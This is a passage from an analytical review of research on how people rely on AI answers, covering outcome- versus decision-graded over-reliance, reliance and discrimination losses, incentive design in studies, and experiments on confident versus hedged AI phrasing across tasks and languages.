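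Hullman and colleagues recommend telling participants exactly how the experimenter will score their responses, but this is a problem when the details make people less truthful. The problem is probably smaller in accept-or-decline games because participants have only three numbers to understand.

### Over-reliance by outcome and by decision

Suppose a hypothetical model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. It phrases 80 answers confidently, and 72 of those are right (90%). It hedges the other 20, and 8 of those are right (40%). A participant can judge the answers only by their wording. The table gives the total score for three policies under four sets of payoffs.

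| Policy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | +1/0/0 | +1/−1/0 | +1/−3/0 | +1/−10/0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 80 | 20 | 80 | 60 | 20 | −120 |
| Accept only strongly worded answers | 72 | 8 | 72 | 64 | 48 | −8 |
| Decline everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With payoffs of +1/−1/0, the best policy is to accept the strongly worded answers and decline the hedged ones, which earns 64 points. A participant who follows it still accepts 8 of the 20 wrong answers, or 40%. Accepting these 8 counts as over-reliance in the outcome sense but not in the decision sense, because an answer with a 90% chance of being right was worth accepting and the participant could not tell which ones were wrong.

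The participant who accepts everything over-relies on all 20 hedged answers in the decision sense. In the outcome sense, accepting the 8 that turned out to be right is appropriate reliance. Declining those 8 is under-reliance in the outcome sense but correct in the decision sense.

The payoffs determine which acceptances are mistakes. With no penalty, accepting everything is best. With a penalty of 10 points, the break-even probability is 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%, so even the strongly worded answers are no longer worth accepting. The wording matters to a good player only if the break-even probability is between 40% and 90%, which requires a penalty between two-thirds of a point and nine points for each point a right answer earns. Outside that range, a sensible participant ignores the wording, so an experimenter would be wrong to conclude from this that people don't notice hedges.

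Fok and Weld call these two ways of judging reliance "outcome-graded" and "strategy-graded", and make two objections to grading by outcome. First, nobody can know whether their reliance is appropriate until the outcome is known. They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment happened to fail. Second, identical decisions can receive opposite grades. If two loan applications are the same in every detail and the AI makes the same recommendation on both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults, following the AI counts as appropriate for one application and inappropriate for the other.

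Fok and Weld also describe two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both of them tell when it is right. Both rely on it almost perfectly by the outcome definition, yet Avery's expected accuracy is 82% and Blake's is 55%. Fok and Weld take this as a reason to measure overall performance instead. This argument seems weaker than the other two, because the difference comes from what Avery and Blake know, which a measure of reliance arguably should leave out.

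Counting outcomes is still useful. A company deciding how its chatbot should phrase answers may care mainly about how many false statements users believe, whether or not they bet sensibly. Outcomes are also easy to count, whereas grading a decision requires knowing what probability the participant could reasonably have assigned to the answer. And if two groups see the same wrong answers in different wording, the difference between their acceptance rates measures the effect of the wording, even if the researcher doesn't know which answers they should have accepted. But the outcome rate doesn't provide a target. A perfect player of the 100-answer game scores 40%, so a researcher who compares participants with 0% will find over-reliance even in someone who plays perfectly.

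When grading by strategy, it is hard to decide what information to count. Fok and Weld list several candidates, including the AI's past accuracy, the details of the case and the content of the AI's recommendation. In the 100-answer game with payoffs of +1/−1/0, accepting everything is the correct policy for someone who knows only that the model is right 80% of the time, but it is over-reliance on 20 answers for someone who has also learned how often answers with each kind of wording are right.

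### Relying too often and relying on the wrong answers

Guo and colleagues turn the decision sense into a set of measurements. They imagine a decision-maker who receives two recommendations, the person's own and the AI's, and picks one. Their quantities are:

- **Reliance level:** how often the decision-maker picks the AI's recommendation when the two differ.
- **Rational baseline:** the average payoff of the better fixed policy, which is either always following the AI or always following the person.
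- **Rational benchmark:** the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely each recommendation is to be right, given everything on display, and picks the better one every time.
- **Mis-reliant benchmark:** the best average payoff available to someone who must follow the AI as often as the real participant did, but may choose the cases.

A participant over-relies if their reliance level is above the ideal decision-maker's and under-relies if it is below. The payoff they lose has two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI at the wrong rate and equals the rational benchmark minus the mis-reliant benchmark. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases and equals the mis-reliant benchmark minus what the participant earned.

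The 100-answer game, scored +1/−1/0, illustrates the split if declining an answer replaces following one's own recommendation. A strongly worded answer is worth 0.8 points on average, and a hedged one is worth −0.2. The benchmark is 64 points and the baseline is 60.

| What the player accepts | Average score | Best score at that rate | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 80 strongly worded answers | 64 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
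| All 100 answers | 60 | 60 | 4 | 0 |
| 50 of the strongly worded answers | 40 | 40 | 24 | 0 |
| 80 answers chosen at random | 48 | 64 | 0 | 16 |
| 90 answers chosen at random | 54 | 62 | 2 | 8 |

The player who accepts 80 answers at random has the right reliance level but still does worse than one who accepts everything. Telling them to trust the model less would not help, since they already accept the right number of answers. They need to notice the hedges when choosing which answers to accept.

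Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between benchmark and baseline to compare experiments with different payoffs. Here the gap is 4 points, so the random player's discrimination loss would be 400% of the gap. Such ratios are hard to interpret when the gap is small, so the raw points are worth reporting too.

Separating the two losses resolves a contradiction in earlier work. Teams of a person and an AI often do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people rely on the AI too little. Yet researchers who counted outcomes often traced the lost performance mainly to people accepting wrong recommendations, which is over-reliance. Suppose, for example, that a person and an AI disagree on 100 true-or-false questions, and the AI is right on 80 of them. The person follows the AI on 60 of those 80 and on 15 of the other 20. They accept 75% of the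 wrong recommendations and reject only 25% of the right ones, so by outcome they look much more over-reliant than under-reliant. But they get only 65 questions right, when they would have got 80 right by always following the AI. Since they followed it equally often whether it was right or wrong, they should rely on it more unless they can learn to tell the cases apart.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, participants answered logical-reasoning questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they led people to over-rely on the AI. Participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their payoff very little. Most of the lost payoff came from following it on the wrong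 questions. If that is right, a general warning to trust the AI less would have recovered only a small part of the loss.

In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by also considering the participants' judgments. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether a person and the AI together could outperform the AI alone. Displaying the model's accuracy produced a smaller discrimination loss than highlighting words in the review, but the reliance losses were similar.

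In the remaining experiment, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether a defendant would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, and others made their own prediction first. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. In the reanalysis, people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss, which means they followed the AI at a better rate. Their discrimination loss was slightly higher, which means they were no better at choosing when to follow it.

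### The assumptions behind the benchmark

The framework assumes that people form their own prediction for each case and consult the AI's recommendation before deciding. Someone who accepts an answer without thinking about the question breaks the first assumption, and Guo and colleagues say this makes the measurements inaccurate. The framework also requires a choice between two recommendations, so it doesn't yet cover numerical answers that a person can move part of the way towards. Discrimination loss can arise from people misjudging either the AI or themselves, and the framework doesn't separate the two causes.

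The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different. If each hotel review is unique, researchers can't tell from the data how often the AI is right about reviews like it. Guo and colleagues therefore compute two versions. The upper version treats the recorded results as the true probabilities, so its ideal decision-maker can pick the right recommendation simply because that is how the case turned out. The lower version groups similar cases and estimates how often each recommendation is right within a group. Their main results use the upper version, which lets in some of the hindsight that the decision sense was supposed to exclude and could exaggerate discrimination loss. They report that their conclusions also held with the lower version, which makes the qualitative findings more credible than the exact size of the losses.

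A more basic objection is that participants don't know what the ideal decision-maker knows. The benchmark is calculated from the actual relationship between the AI's recommendations and the truth, while a participant may never have seen the AI's accuracy. Someone who accepts a hedged answer in the 100-answer game loses 0.2 points on average compared with the benchmark. If nobody told them that hedged answers are right only 40% of the time, it seems unfair to call accepting one an error of judgment.

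Hullman and colleagues accept the point and conclude that a researcher may say participants decided badly only if the experiment gave them enough information to work out, in principle, what a good decision was. Otherwise the researcher is also grading participants on whether they happened to start with the right beliefs. They checked 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 7 gave participants enough information in every condition. Another 3 did so in some conditions, 25 did so in none, and 4 described their procedure too vaguely to tell.

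Telling participants the AI's overall accuracy may not be enough, because in the 100-answer game it would make accepting everything look correct. Accepting a hedged answer would be a clear mistake only if participants also knew how often hedged answers are right, either because the experimenter told them or because they had seen enough examples. They would learn this slowly from feedback during the game. The first 20 answers would include about 4 hedged ones, of which 1 or 2 would be right, and 4 answers are too few to tell 40% accuracy from 60% with confidence.

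The stated accuracy also has to match what participants experience. Hullman and colleagues found studies that reported a model's accuracy on its test data and then showed participants a selection of cases on which the model did better or worse. Schemmer and colleagues would have had the same problem if they had told participants their classifier's overall accuracy, because they picked reviews on which it did much worse.

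Once participants have the information they need, a poor score can have four sources, which Hullman and colleagues define in general terms and which the 100-answer game makes concrete:

- **Prior loss:** the participant starts with a wrong belief, for example that hedged answers from this model are right 70% of the time, despite what the instructions said.
- **Receiver loss:** they read too quickly and miss the word "maybe".
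- **Updating loss:** they notice it but don't lower their estimate far enough.
- **Optimisation loss:** they correctly put the chance at 40% and accept anyway, perhaps because they misjudge the payoffs.

A participant may also have misunderstood the task altogether, and that can look like any of the four.

People's general knowledge of what "I'm not sure, maybe" means does not fill the gap. Hullman and colleagues argue that when a study relies on this kind of knowledge, participants have to share the researcher's beliefs to score well. One person may reasonably take "maybe" from a chatbot as a serious warning, while another, used to chatbots that hedge everything, may reasonably ignore it. Where people's own knowledge matters, Hullman and colleagues suggest recording their independent answer first and counting it as part of the available information, as Guo and colleagues do.

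They also don't claim that people are, or should be, perfectly rational. They use the ideal decision-maker as a benchmark. Their restriction applies only to claims that people decided badly. An experiment that assigns wording at random can still show that strengtheners make people accept more wrong answers than weakeners do, even if participants knew nothing about the model's accuracy. That result would establish that phrasing causes over-reliance in the outcome sense, but not whether the participants decided badly.

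### How studies pay participants

Researchers often choose payments without much regard to the decisions those payments reward. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers in which crowdworkers made decisions with help from an AI. Of these, 83 mentioned base pay, 52 mentioned a bonus, and 47 mentioned both. By these totals, 36 mentioned base pay alone, but the review reports 41. Few papers explained how they set the amounts. The search ended in November 2023, so the review probably includes few experiments with chatbots.

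Flat pay makes the break-even probability undefined, because right answers, wrong answers and declined answers all earn the same. Participants may still want to be right, but the researcher can't say how they ought to weigh a wrong answer against a missed right one. Working out an answer also takes effort, and someone on a flat fee earns the most per minute by accepting every AI answer. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) notes that researchers usually assume money can increase that effort. Of the 39 studies Hullman and colleagues examined, 14 paid a flat amount.

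Most bonuses in Kaur and colleagues' review depended on performance, usually accuracy, but they rewarded different behaviour:

- One study paid $0.05 for each review a participant labelled correctly. This carries no penalty, but participants had to label every review, so the best policy was to give the more likely label and not to accept the AI's blindly.
- Another paid 5 cents for a correct final prediction and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one. With a prediction required every time, the penalty widened the gap between right and wrong from 5 cents to 7 without changing the best choice. If participants could have declined for nothing, the break-even probability would have been 2 ÷ 7, or 29%.
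- A third paid $5 to anyone whose accuracy was above 65%. In a task of 20 questions, a participant who had 14 right after the sixteenth would have had no financial reason to think about the last four.
- A fourth gave large bonuses to the two participants who made the most virtual money. Someone far behind in such a contest has little to lose by accepting answers that are probably wrong.

Some studies pay for only one decision, picked at random. Since any decision might be the one that counts, the best choice on each is the same as if every decision were paid, but the stakes per decision are small. A $1 bonus for one of 20 decisions is worth 5 cents per decision on average.

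Participants' beliefs about their pay matter more than what they eventually receive. Only 5 of the 97 papers discussed how they had explained the payments. One of them included a question about the reward in a comprehension test. In another study, the researchers told participants that at least the top half would receive a $2 bonus for thoroughness, then paid it to everyone. Those participants thought they were competing for the bonus, so their decisions have to be judged on that basis.

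Studies that pay for performance often analyse it with a different rule from the one that set the payments. Only 7 of the 39 studies in Hullman and colleagues' sample used the same rule for both. The mismatch matters most when a game has a penalty. In a +1/−3/0 version of the 100-answer game, a participant who declines all the hedged answers earns 48 points, compared with 20 for accepting every answer. But a researcher who counts the right answers accepted will record a fall from 80 to 72.

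## Trivia games that vary only the phrasing

For their capital-city game, Zhou and colleagues picked the countries whose capitals rank as hardest on Sporcle, an online trivia site, and had an imaginary AI agent called Marvin answer questions about them. The researchers decided in advance which of Marvin's answers would be wrong and how Marvin would phrase each one. The phrases were realistic because they came from the expressions of certainty and doubt that nine language models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families had produced most often. In autumn 2023, the researchers recruited English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid online studies.

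### Judging the opening words alone

In the first experiment, which Zhou and colleagues call the control setting, 25 people each saw 106 questions. Each question appeared with only the beginning of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's...", without the answer. Participants chose between relying on Marvin and looking the answer up themselves later. These choices had no payoffs because the researchers introduced points only in the later experiments.

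| How Marvin's reply began | How often participants relied on it |
|---|---|
| With a strengthener | 89.4% |
| As a plain statement | 86.3% |
| With a weakener | 9.5% |

The 80-point gap between strengtheners and weakeners is very large for an experiment of this kind. Leaving out the answer helps explain it, because participants had to choose based on the opening words and perhaps the country, which drew attention to those words. Over 106 screens, the opening was the only useful thing that changed, and a participant trying to do what the researchers seemed to want would have sorted the replies by how sure they sounded. In an ordinary chat, "maybe" is one word in a longer reply and easy to skip. The gap is therefore better evidence of how people interpret these phrases when they pay attention to them than of how much a hedge would change what people do with a real chatbot.

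The averages also hide a wide middle range. These are some of the results for individual phrases:

| Opening | Participants who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |
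| "I know it's" | 100% |

The 44% for "I think it's" reflects disagreement among participants about whether "I think" was good enough, since each person had to choose one option or the other. It doesn't mean that they thought such answers had a 44% chance of being right. Zhou and colleagues see this disagreement as a risk, because a model that often uses "I think" will reassure some users and warn others.

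The figures for single phrases are rough, since each participant accounts for four percentage points. "I am not confident, maybe it's" appears twice in the published list, at 0% and 8%, and the same phrase with "I'm" is at 20%. Some of the larger differences may be real, such as the one between "probable" (24%) and "likely" (68%), but a gap of ten or fifteen points is too small to justify choosing one phrase over another for a chatbot.

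### What a strengthener adds to a plain statement

Participants relied on answers with strengtheners ("I'm certain it's Luganville") only three points more often than on plain statements ("It's Luganville"), and 25 people are too few to establish a difference that small. The contrast in the first table therefore comes almost entirely from hedges making people less willing to rely on an answer.

If the result holds outside the game, a developer would do little good by removing "I'm certain" from a chatbot's wrong answers, because people would accept the plain version nearly as often. Adding "I'm not sure, maybe" would help much more. Zhou and colleagues recommend that models hedge without being asked and save plain statements for answers they are confident in.

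This result may not mean that strengtheners do nothing. Participants already relied on plain statements 86% of the time, so strengtheners could have added at most 14 percentage points. A phrase like "I'm certain" could have a larger effect where people doubt plain answers more, perhaps because a mistake would have serious consequences.

The other reason is that every participant saw all three kinds of opening mixed together. When an agent's answers often include "maybe", an answer without it suggests that there is no doubt this time. A person whose chatbot never hedges can't draw that inference, and might be either more or less suspicious of its plain statements. An experiment could test this by giving one group only plain statements and another only strengtheners, but the control setting doesn't separate the groups this way.

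### Fifty rounds with feedback

Zhou and colleagues then recruited three new groups of 25 to play for points. In each of 50 rounds, the player saw a question and Marvin's full answer, such as "I'm certain it's Ngerulmud" for the capital of Palau, and chose whether to rely on it. The game then showed the result of that choice and an updated score.

| | Marvin is right | Marvin is wrong |
|---|---|---|
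| **Rely on Marvin** | +1 | −1 |
| **Look up the answer** | 0 | 0 |

Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on Marvin would finish with 0 points, as would one who always looked the answer up. To do better, players had to use the wording or already know some capitals. The three groups differed in how well the wording matched the answers:

- In the calibrated group, right answers had strengtheners and wrong answers had weakeners throughout.
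- In the overconfident group, five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds had strengtheners, for example "I'm sure the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville". The last 30 rounds were calibrated.
- In the underconfident group, five right answers in the first 20 rounds had weakeners, for example "I'm not certain, but maybe the capital of Vanuatu is Port Vila". The last 30 rounds were again calibrated.

Players in the calibrated group learned the pattern quickly. In the early rounds they relied on 94% of answers with strengtheners and 7% of those with weakeners. After about 20 rounds, these figures were 99% and 1%. Over the whole game, they made the right choice (relying on a right answer or looking up a wrong one) 97% of the time. This confirms that they were using the wording, because hardly anyone could have done so well from their own knowledge of obscure capitals.

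The other two groups did worse:

| Group | Right choices in the first 20 rounds | Right choices in the last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident | 66% | 98% |

In the first 20 rounds, the overconfident group relied on 81% of the strongly worded answers, although only 66% of those answers were right. They relied on 73% of the strongly worded answers that were wrong. Zhou and colleagues describe this as over-reliance.

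### Was it a mistake to believe Marvin?

Accepting the strongly worded wrong answers was over-reliance in the outcome sense but not in the decision sense, at least for a player who could judge only by the wording. Strongly worded answers were right 66% of the time, and this scoring requires only 50% to break even, so accepting one gained about a third of a point on average. Zhou and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it follows from their figures.

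The same figures make it possible to estimate how well players could have done. If five strongly worded answers were wrong and 66% were right, there were about 15 in the first 20 rounds, of which 10 were right. If half of the answers in those rounds were wrong, the other five answers had weakeners and were all wrong. The simple policies then come out like this:

| Policy for the first 20 rounds | Points | Right choices |
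|---|---|---|
| Rely on everything | 0 | 50% |
| Rely on the 15 strongly worded answers | 5 | 75% |
| Look everything up | 0 | 50% |

A player who followed the wording perfectly would make the right choice about 75% of the time, and the players averaged 76%. (The separate reliance rates imply a figure a few points lower, so the reconstruction isn't exact.) The researchers had made the wording less informative than it was for the calibrated group, which averaged 97%, so the drop doesn't show that players used the wording badly.

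Scoring by points gives a similar result. Players relied on 81% of the strongly worded answers overall and 73% of the wrong ones, which implies that they relied on about 85% of the right ones. A player with those rates would earn about 4.9 points from the 15 answers, compared with 5 for accepting them all, so if anything the players rejected a few too many.

Players didn't know the 66% in advance. But a player who starts out assuming that "I'm certain" usually means the answer is right, and then sees about two in three turn out right, has little reason to stop relying on such answers. An unlucky run of errors at the start could justify some doubt. Players couldn't tell from feedback alone which of the next strongly worded answers would be wrong, though a few might have used a pattern in the errors. To keep the wrong answers consistent, the researchers always used the country's largest city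 that wasn't the capital, so a player who recognised a city as large and well known had a slight reason to be suspicious.

Whether relying on Marvin counts as over-reliance also depends on the value the game gives to looking something up. That value is 0 points, so choosing "look up the answer" amounts to skipping the question, which makes relying on Marvin more attractive than it should be. In ordinary life, a person who looks up the capital of Vanuatu finds out that it is Port Vila. If looking it up earned the point for a right answer, minus a deduction for effort, it would beat relying on Marvin unless the deduction was more than two-thirds of a point. Checking a capital takes a few seconds, so a person who instead accepted answers with a one-in-three chance of being wrong would usually be over-relying in the decision sense too.

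This weakens the suggestion that the players were careless or gullible, but not the causal finding that people will usually accept a wrong answer about something they don't know if it is phrased confidently.

### After the wording improves

The last 30 rounds give stronger evidence, because by then the wording always distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and a player who followed it would have made every choice correctly. The overconfident group made the right choice in 86% of these rounds, compared with 98% for the underconfident group. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people form an impression of a model early, and that a bad impression from overconfident answers lasts even when the model improves.

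Most of the remaining mistakes were probably rejections of right answers, not over-reliance. Across the game, the overconfident group relied on 9% of answers with weakeners. If that rate also applied to the last 30 rounds, and half of those rounds had strengtheners, an average accuracy of 86% would mean that players relied on only about 81% of the strongly worded answers, all of which were right. On that estimate, being misled by confident errors had made players too suspicious, a harm of overconfident phrasing that a count of accepted wrong answers would miss.

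Zhou and colleagues also report that overconfident answers made players more willing to rely on weakeners, at 9% compared with 3% in the control setting. However, the control figure in their own table is 9.5%, which would mean there was no increase. The calibrated group relied on weakeners 7% of the time early on and 1% later, which gives some support to the idea that the overconfident group had come to interpret hedges less reliably. The reported increase is still much less secure than the other findings.

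The underconfident group's low score in the first 20 rounds needs the same analysis as the overconfident group's. Zhou and colleagues describe these players as under-reliant on weakeners. But if half the answers in those rounds were right, about 15 answers had weakeners and only five of those were right, so looking them up was usually the better choice. A player who relied on every answer with a strengthener and looked up every answer with a weakener would have chosen correctly 75% of the time. The players chose correctly 66% of the time, so they could have done better, but relying on answers with weakeners more often would not have helped.

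It is unclear why players recovered from underconfident wording but not from overconfident wording. The scoring may be part of the reason. A player who trusted a confident error lost a point, while a player who looked up an answer that turned out to be right only missed the chance to gain one. Either mistake left the player one point worse off than the other choice would have, but players may feel a lost point more strongly and remember it longer. A version of the game that deducted a point for looking up a right answer would help separate the effect of the wording from that of the scoring.

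### Limits of the game

Zhou and colleagues told players that their score wouldn't affect their pay, which averaged $17.77 an hour. They call the task "self-incentivized", meaning that players should want a good score for its own sake. The calibrated group's results show that most people who stayed in the analysis were trying, but the game can't show whether they would have been more careful about strongly worded answers with their own money at risk.

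The researchers removed the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to exclude people who were clicking without reading. This is risky because the score is also what the experiment is meant to measure. Suppose 20 players in the calibrated group make the right choice 97% of the time and five ignore the markers and get 50%. The average is 97% without those five and about 88% with them. Some of the five may be clicking at random, but others may be sincere players who don't notice hedges, and a study of hedging should include them. The removal could also affect the groups differently. In the calibrated group it removes people who ignored the wording, while in the overconfident group it may remove people who distrusted Marvin after being misled. A check that doesn't depend on the score, such as a question with an obvious answer, would avoid both problems.

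With about 25 people in a group, a few unusual players can move an average by several points. That would not erase the large differences in the control setting, but the gap between 86% and 98% is less certain and should be tested with more people before anyone relies on it heavily.

Using questions players couldn't answer themselves makes the results hard to generalise, because people often ask chatbots about things they partly understand and may reject a confident answer that looks wrong. The task was also imaginary, since players had no use for facts such as the capital of Palau, and those who chose to look an answer up didn't have to do it. A more realistic measure records what people do to check an answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), which tests how different levels of detail about a model's uncertainty affect users, the researchers logged whether participants opened the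 links the model provided or searched the web themselves.

### The same marker from a different agent

Two follow-up projects reused the basic task to test whether a marker always has the same effect. Kaitlyn Zhou, the lead researcher on the Marvin game, is an author on both, so they are useful extensions but not independent replications.

The first is a set of three experiments from *REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), each with 50 new participants. As in the control setting, participants saw only the opening of each reply. The scoring was the same as in the 50-round game, and participants again knew that it didn't affect their pay. Each person played with several agents, so the researchers could compare the same person's choices across agents. This matters because people differ so much in what they take "I think" to mean. The experiments concentrated on moderate markers such as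 "I believe it's" and "I'm pretty sure it's", which had split participants before. They left out plain statements because participants in the earlier work had relied on them nearly every time.

One experiment gave people two agents that answered the same 30 geography questions. Both agents used the same 20 moderate markers, but the confident agent also used 10 strengtheners and the unconfident agent 10 weakeners.

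| Marker | Reliance on the confident agent | Reliance on the unconfident agent |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthener | 95.2% | not used |
| Moderate marker | 52.4% | 57.4% |
| Weakener | not used | 9.6% |

Participants relied on the same moderate phrases five points more often when the unconfident agent used them (54% versus 49% in the paper's text). The difference was larger for some phrases, at about 20% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 18% for "I think it's". This is probably because people judge a phrase against the others an agent uses, so "I think" sounds doubtful from an agent that often says "I'm certain" but fairly confident from one that often says "it could be". Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research in which listeners adjusted in the same way to how other people use words like "probably" and "might".

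The reported significance test makes this gap look much more certain than it is. Fifty people each judged 20 moderate openings from each agent, giving 1,000 choices per agent. A simple comparison of 52.4% and 57.4% gives a t statistic of about 2.2, just past the usual threshold for significance, but the paper reports about 62. That figure appears to come from taking 1,000 bootstrap resamples (random redraws from the same data) and treating each one as a new observation, although redrawing adds no information. The contrast effect is still plausible and fits the earlier research, and comparing each person's choices across agents might strengthen the case for it.

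The contrast effect is also small compared with the effect of the markers themselves. Averaged over all 30 openings, participants relied on the confident agent about 67% of the time and on the unconfident one about 41%. They rated the confident agent as more competent (3.35 out of 5, versus 2.45), and 74% were willing to work with it again, versus 40% for the other. Participants never saw how often either agent was right, so these ratings reflect how the agents talked. For the same reason, a company that chose between two versions of a chatbot by asking users which they preferred could end up with the more confident one.

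### Subjects and greetings

Another of the three experiments varied the subject of the questions. Participants relied on answers to mathematical questions somewhat more often than on answers about philosophy, religion or law, even when the markers were the same.

| Marker | College maths | Abstract algebra | Philosophy | World religions | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthener | 90.1% | 87.0% | 89.1% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
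| Moderate marker | 58.5% | 59.8% | 52.7% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Weakener | 14.6% | 12.0% | 6.2% | 6.8% | 7.3% |

Zhou and colleagues suggest that people still think of computers as good at calculating, and apply this belief to language models, which don't work like calculators. People may also have felt less able to check the mathematical answers. One question asked about a criterion for polynomials that few people will have heard of, and "I'll look it up myself later" is less appealing if you might not understand what you find. The design can't separate these explanations, because the subjects differ in difficulty as well as in how much calculation they involve. A pilot with other subjects found a similar but weaker pattern. Participants relied on moderate markers 58% of the time for accounting and 56% for clinical knowledge, compared with 52% for both trivia and law, but psychology, which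 involves little calculation, was also at 56%.

The remaining experiment added a friendly greeting, such as "I'm happy to help!", to half of one agent's replies. A second agent used the same markers with no greetings. The greetings raised ratings of the agent's warmth by 33% and of its competence by 8%, but reliance by only 1.7% on average. "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance the most, by 2.9%, and "I'm here to help" had almost no effect.

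A much larger figure, 30%, appears in summaries of this work. The later conference version, *REL-A.I.* by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2025), covers nine studies with 450 participants. According to its abstract, polite openings lead people to see models as more competent and in turn to rely on them 30% more. In the 2024 version, the 30% is the difference in reliance between groups of participants, sorted by how much more or less competent the greeting agent had seemed to them. The researchers didn't assign participants to those groups, so the difference isn't an effect of the greeting. Participants also rated each agent after playing with it, so those who had relied on it more may have judged it more competent as a result. The 1.7% is therefore the relevant figure for deciding whether a chatbot should greet its users.

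The context effects were a few points each, whereas replacing a weakener with a strengthener changed reliance by 75 to 83 points in each of the five subjects. The results also replicate the main finding of the control setting in new participants, who relied on more than 80% of strengtheners and fewer than 15% of weakeners.

### The same person in two languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested whether the pattern extends beyond English. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, who rated themselves as advanced or better. Each participant judged 30 openings in English and 30 in the other language. In each language, five openings had strengtheners, five had weakeners, 15 had moderate markers and five were plain statements. The questions were again about hard capitals, and participants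 chose between "Use the AI's response" and "I'll look it up myself later". As before, the answers were missing. The paper describes no scoring, so the study measured stated choices and was not an incentivised game.

| Language | Reliance on strengtheners |
|---|---|
| English | 66.3% |
| French | 54.5% |
| German | 61.9% |
| Japanese | 78.9% |

Direct comparisons with the English figure are misleading because it is an average over all three bilingual groups. The 12-point gap between French and English, for example, comes partly from comparing different people. When Rathi and colleagues compared each person's choices in their two languages, they found that people treated French markers about the same as English ones. German speakers relied on strengtheners a little less in German than in English. Each of the three non-English figures comes from only 225 choices (45 people with five openings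 each), so they could easily be off by several points.

The English result is much lower than the 83% to 95% in the experiments with US participants, so the 90% figure from the Marvin game doesn't apply to every group. The bilingual participants may have been more sceptical, or the lack of points may have made looking things up more attractive. The phrases also differed. Rathi and colleagues used expressions from newer models, and the ones they counted as strong in English included "It must be", which can sound more like a deduction than a claim to know. In every language, though, people relied on strengtheners more than on moderate markers or weakeners. Rathi and colleagues also report that people tend to rely on plain statements even more than on strengtheners, which supports the earlier finding that removing words of certainty wouldn't make an answer much less convincing.

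Results were generally similar across languages, except in Japanese. The same people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on one in English. Rathi and colleagues attribute this to how common hedges are in Japanese. Speakers often end a statement with an expression that translates as "I think" even when they have little doubt, so listeners learn not to take it as a serious warning. This would be the contrast effect from the two-agent experiment across a whole language, where hedges have less effect because they are the norm.

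The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because participants relied more on moderate markers and strengtheners in Japanese as well. Discounting hedges would not obviously make strong phrases more persuasive. Perhaps strong phrases stand out more in a language where people usually soften what they say. The Japanese expressions that the researchers classed as weak or strong may also have differed in strength from the English ones. Native or advanced speakers rated each expression, but they agreed only moderately, and slightly less in Japanese than in English.

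A developer therefore can't translate hedges that work in English and expect the same caution from users. Rathi and colleagues estimate the risk by multiplying the reliance rate for strengtheners by the share of a model's strongly worded answers that are wrong. For GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, this gives 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. These figures are projections, since participants never saw an answer. The error rates also come from exam questions in many subjects, where a reader might sometimes notice that a confident answer is wrong, while the reliance rates come from questions about capitals that almost nobody knows. And the estimate covers only strongly worded answers. Most of the markers that GPT-4o produced in Japanese were hedges, so a full comparison of the two languages would also need to count how many hedged wrong answers people accept.

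## Confident phrasing when people can judge the answer themselves

Unlike players of the capital-city game, people with an ordinary question can often use what they already know, weigh the AI's reasons or search the web. In experiments that allow this, hedging still makes people accept fewer answers, but the effect is far smaller than the 80-point gap in the Marvin control setting.

### Medical questions with the web available

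Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 US crowdworkers eight yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether an adult who has never had chickenpox can get shingles. Participants could use any resource they liked. The researchers assigned them at random to four groups:

- **Control:** they saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, with links and no hedges.
- **First-person doubt:** half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like".
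- **Impersonal doubt:** half began with a phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".
- **No AI:** they saw only the questions.

The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and the researchers chose questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong. They chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedging did not indicate whether an answer was right. Everyone earned a flat $5 with no bonus for accuracy, so this was not an incentivised game.

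| | Control | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer was right | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Participant reported searching the web | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |
| Willingness to depend on the AI (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | not asked |

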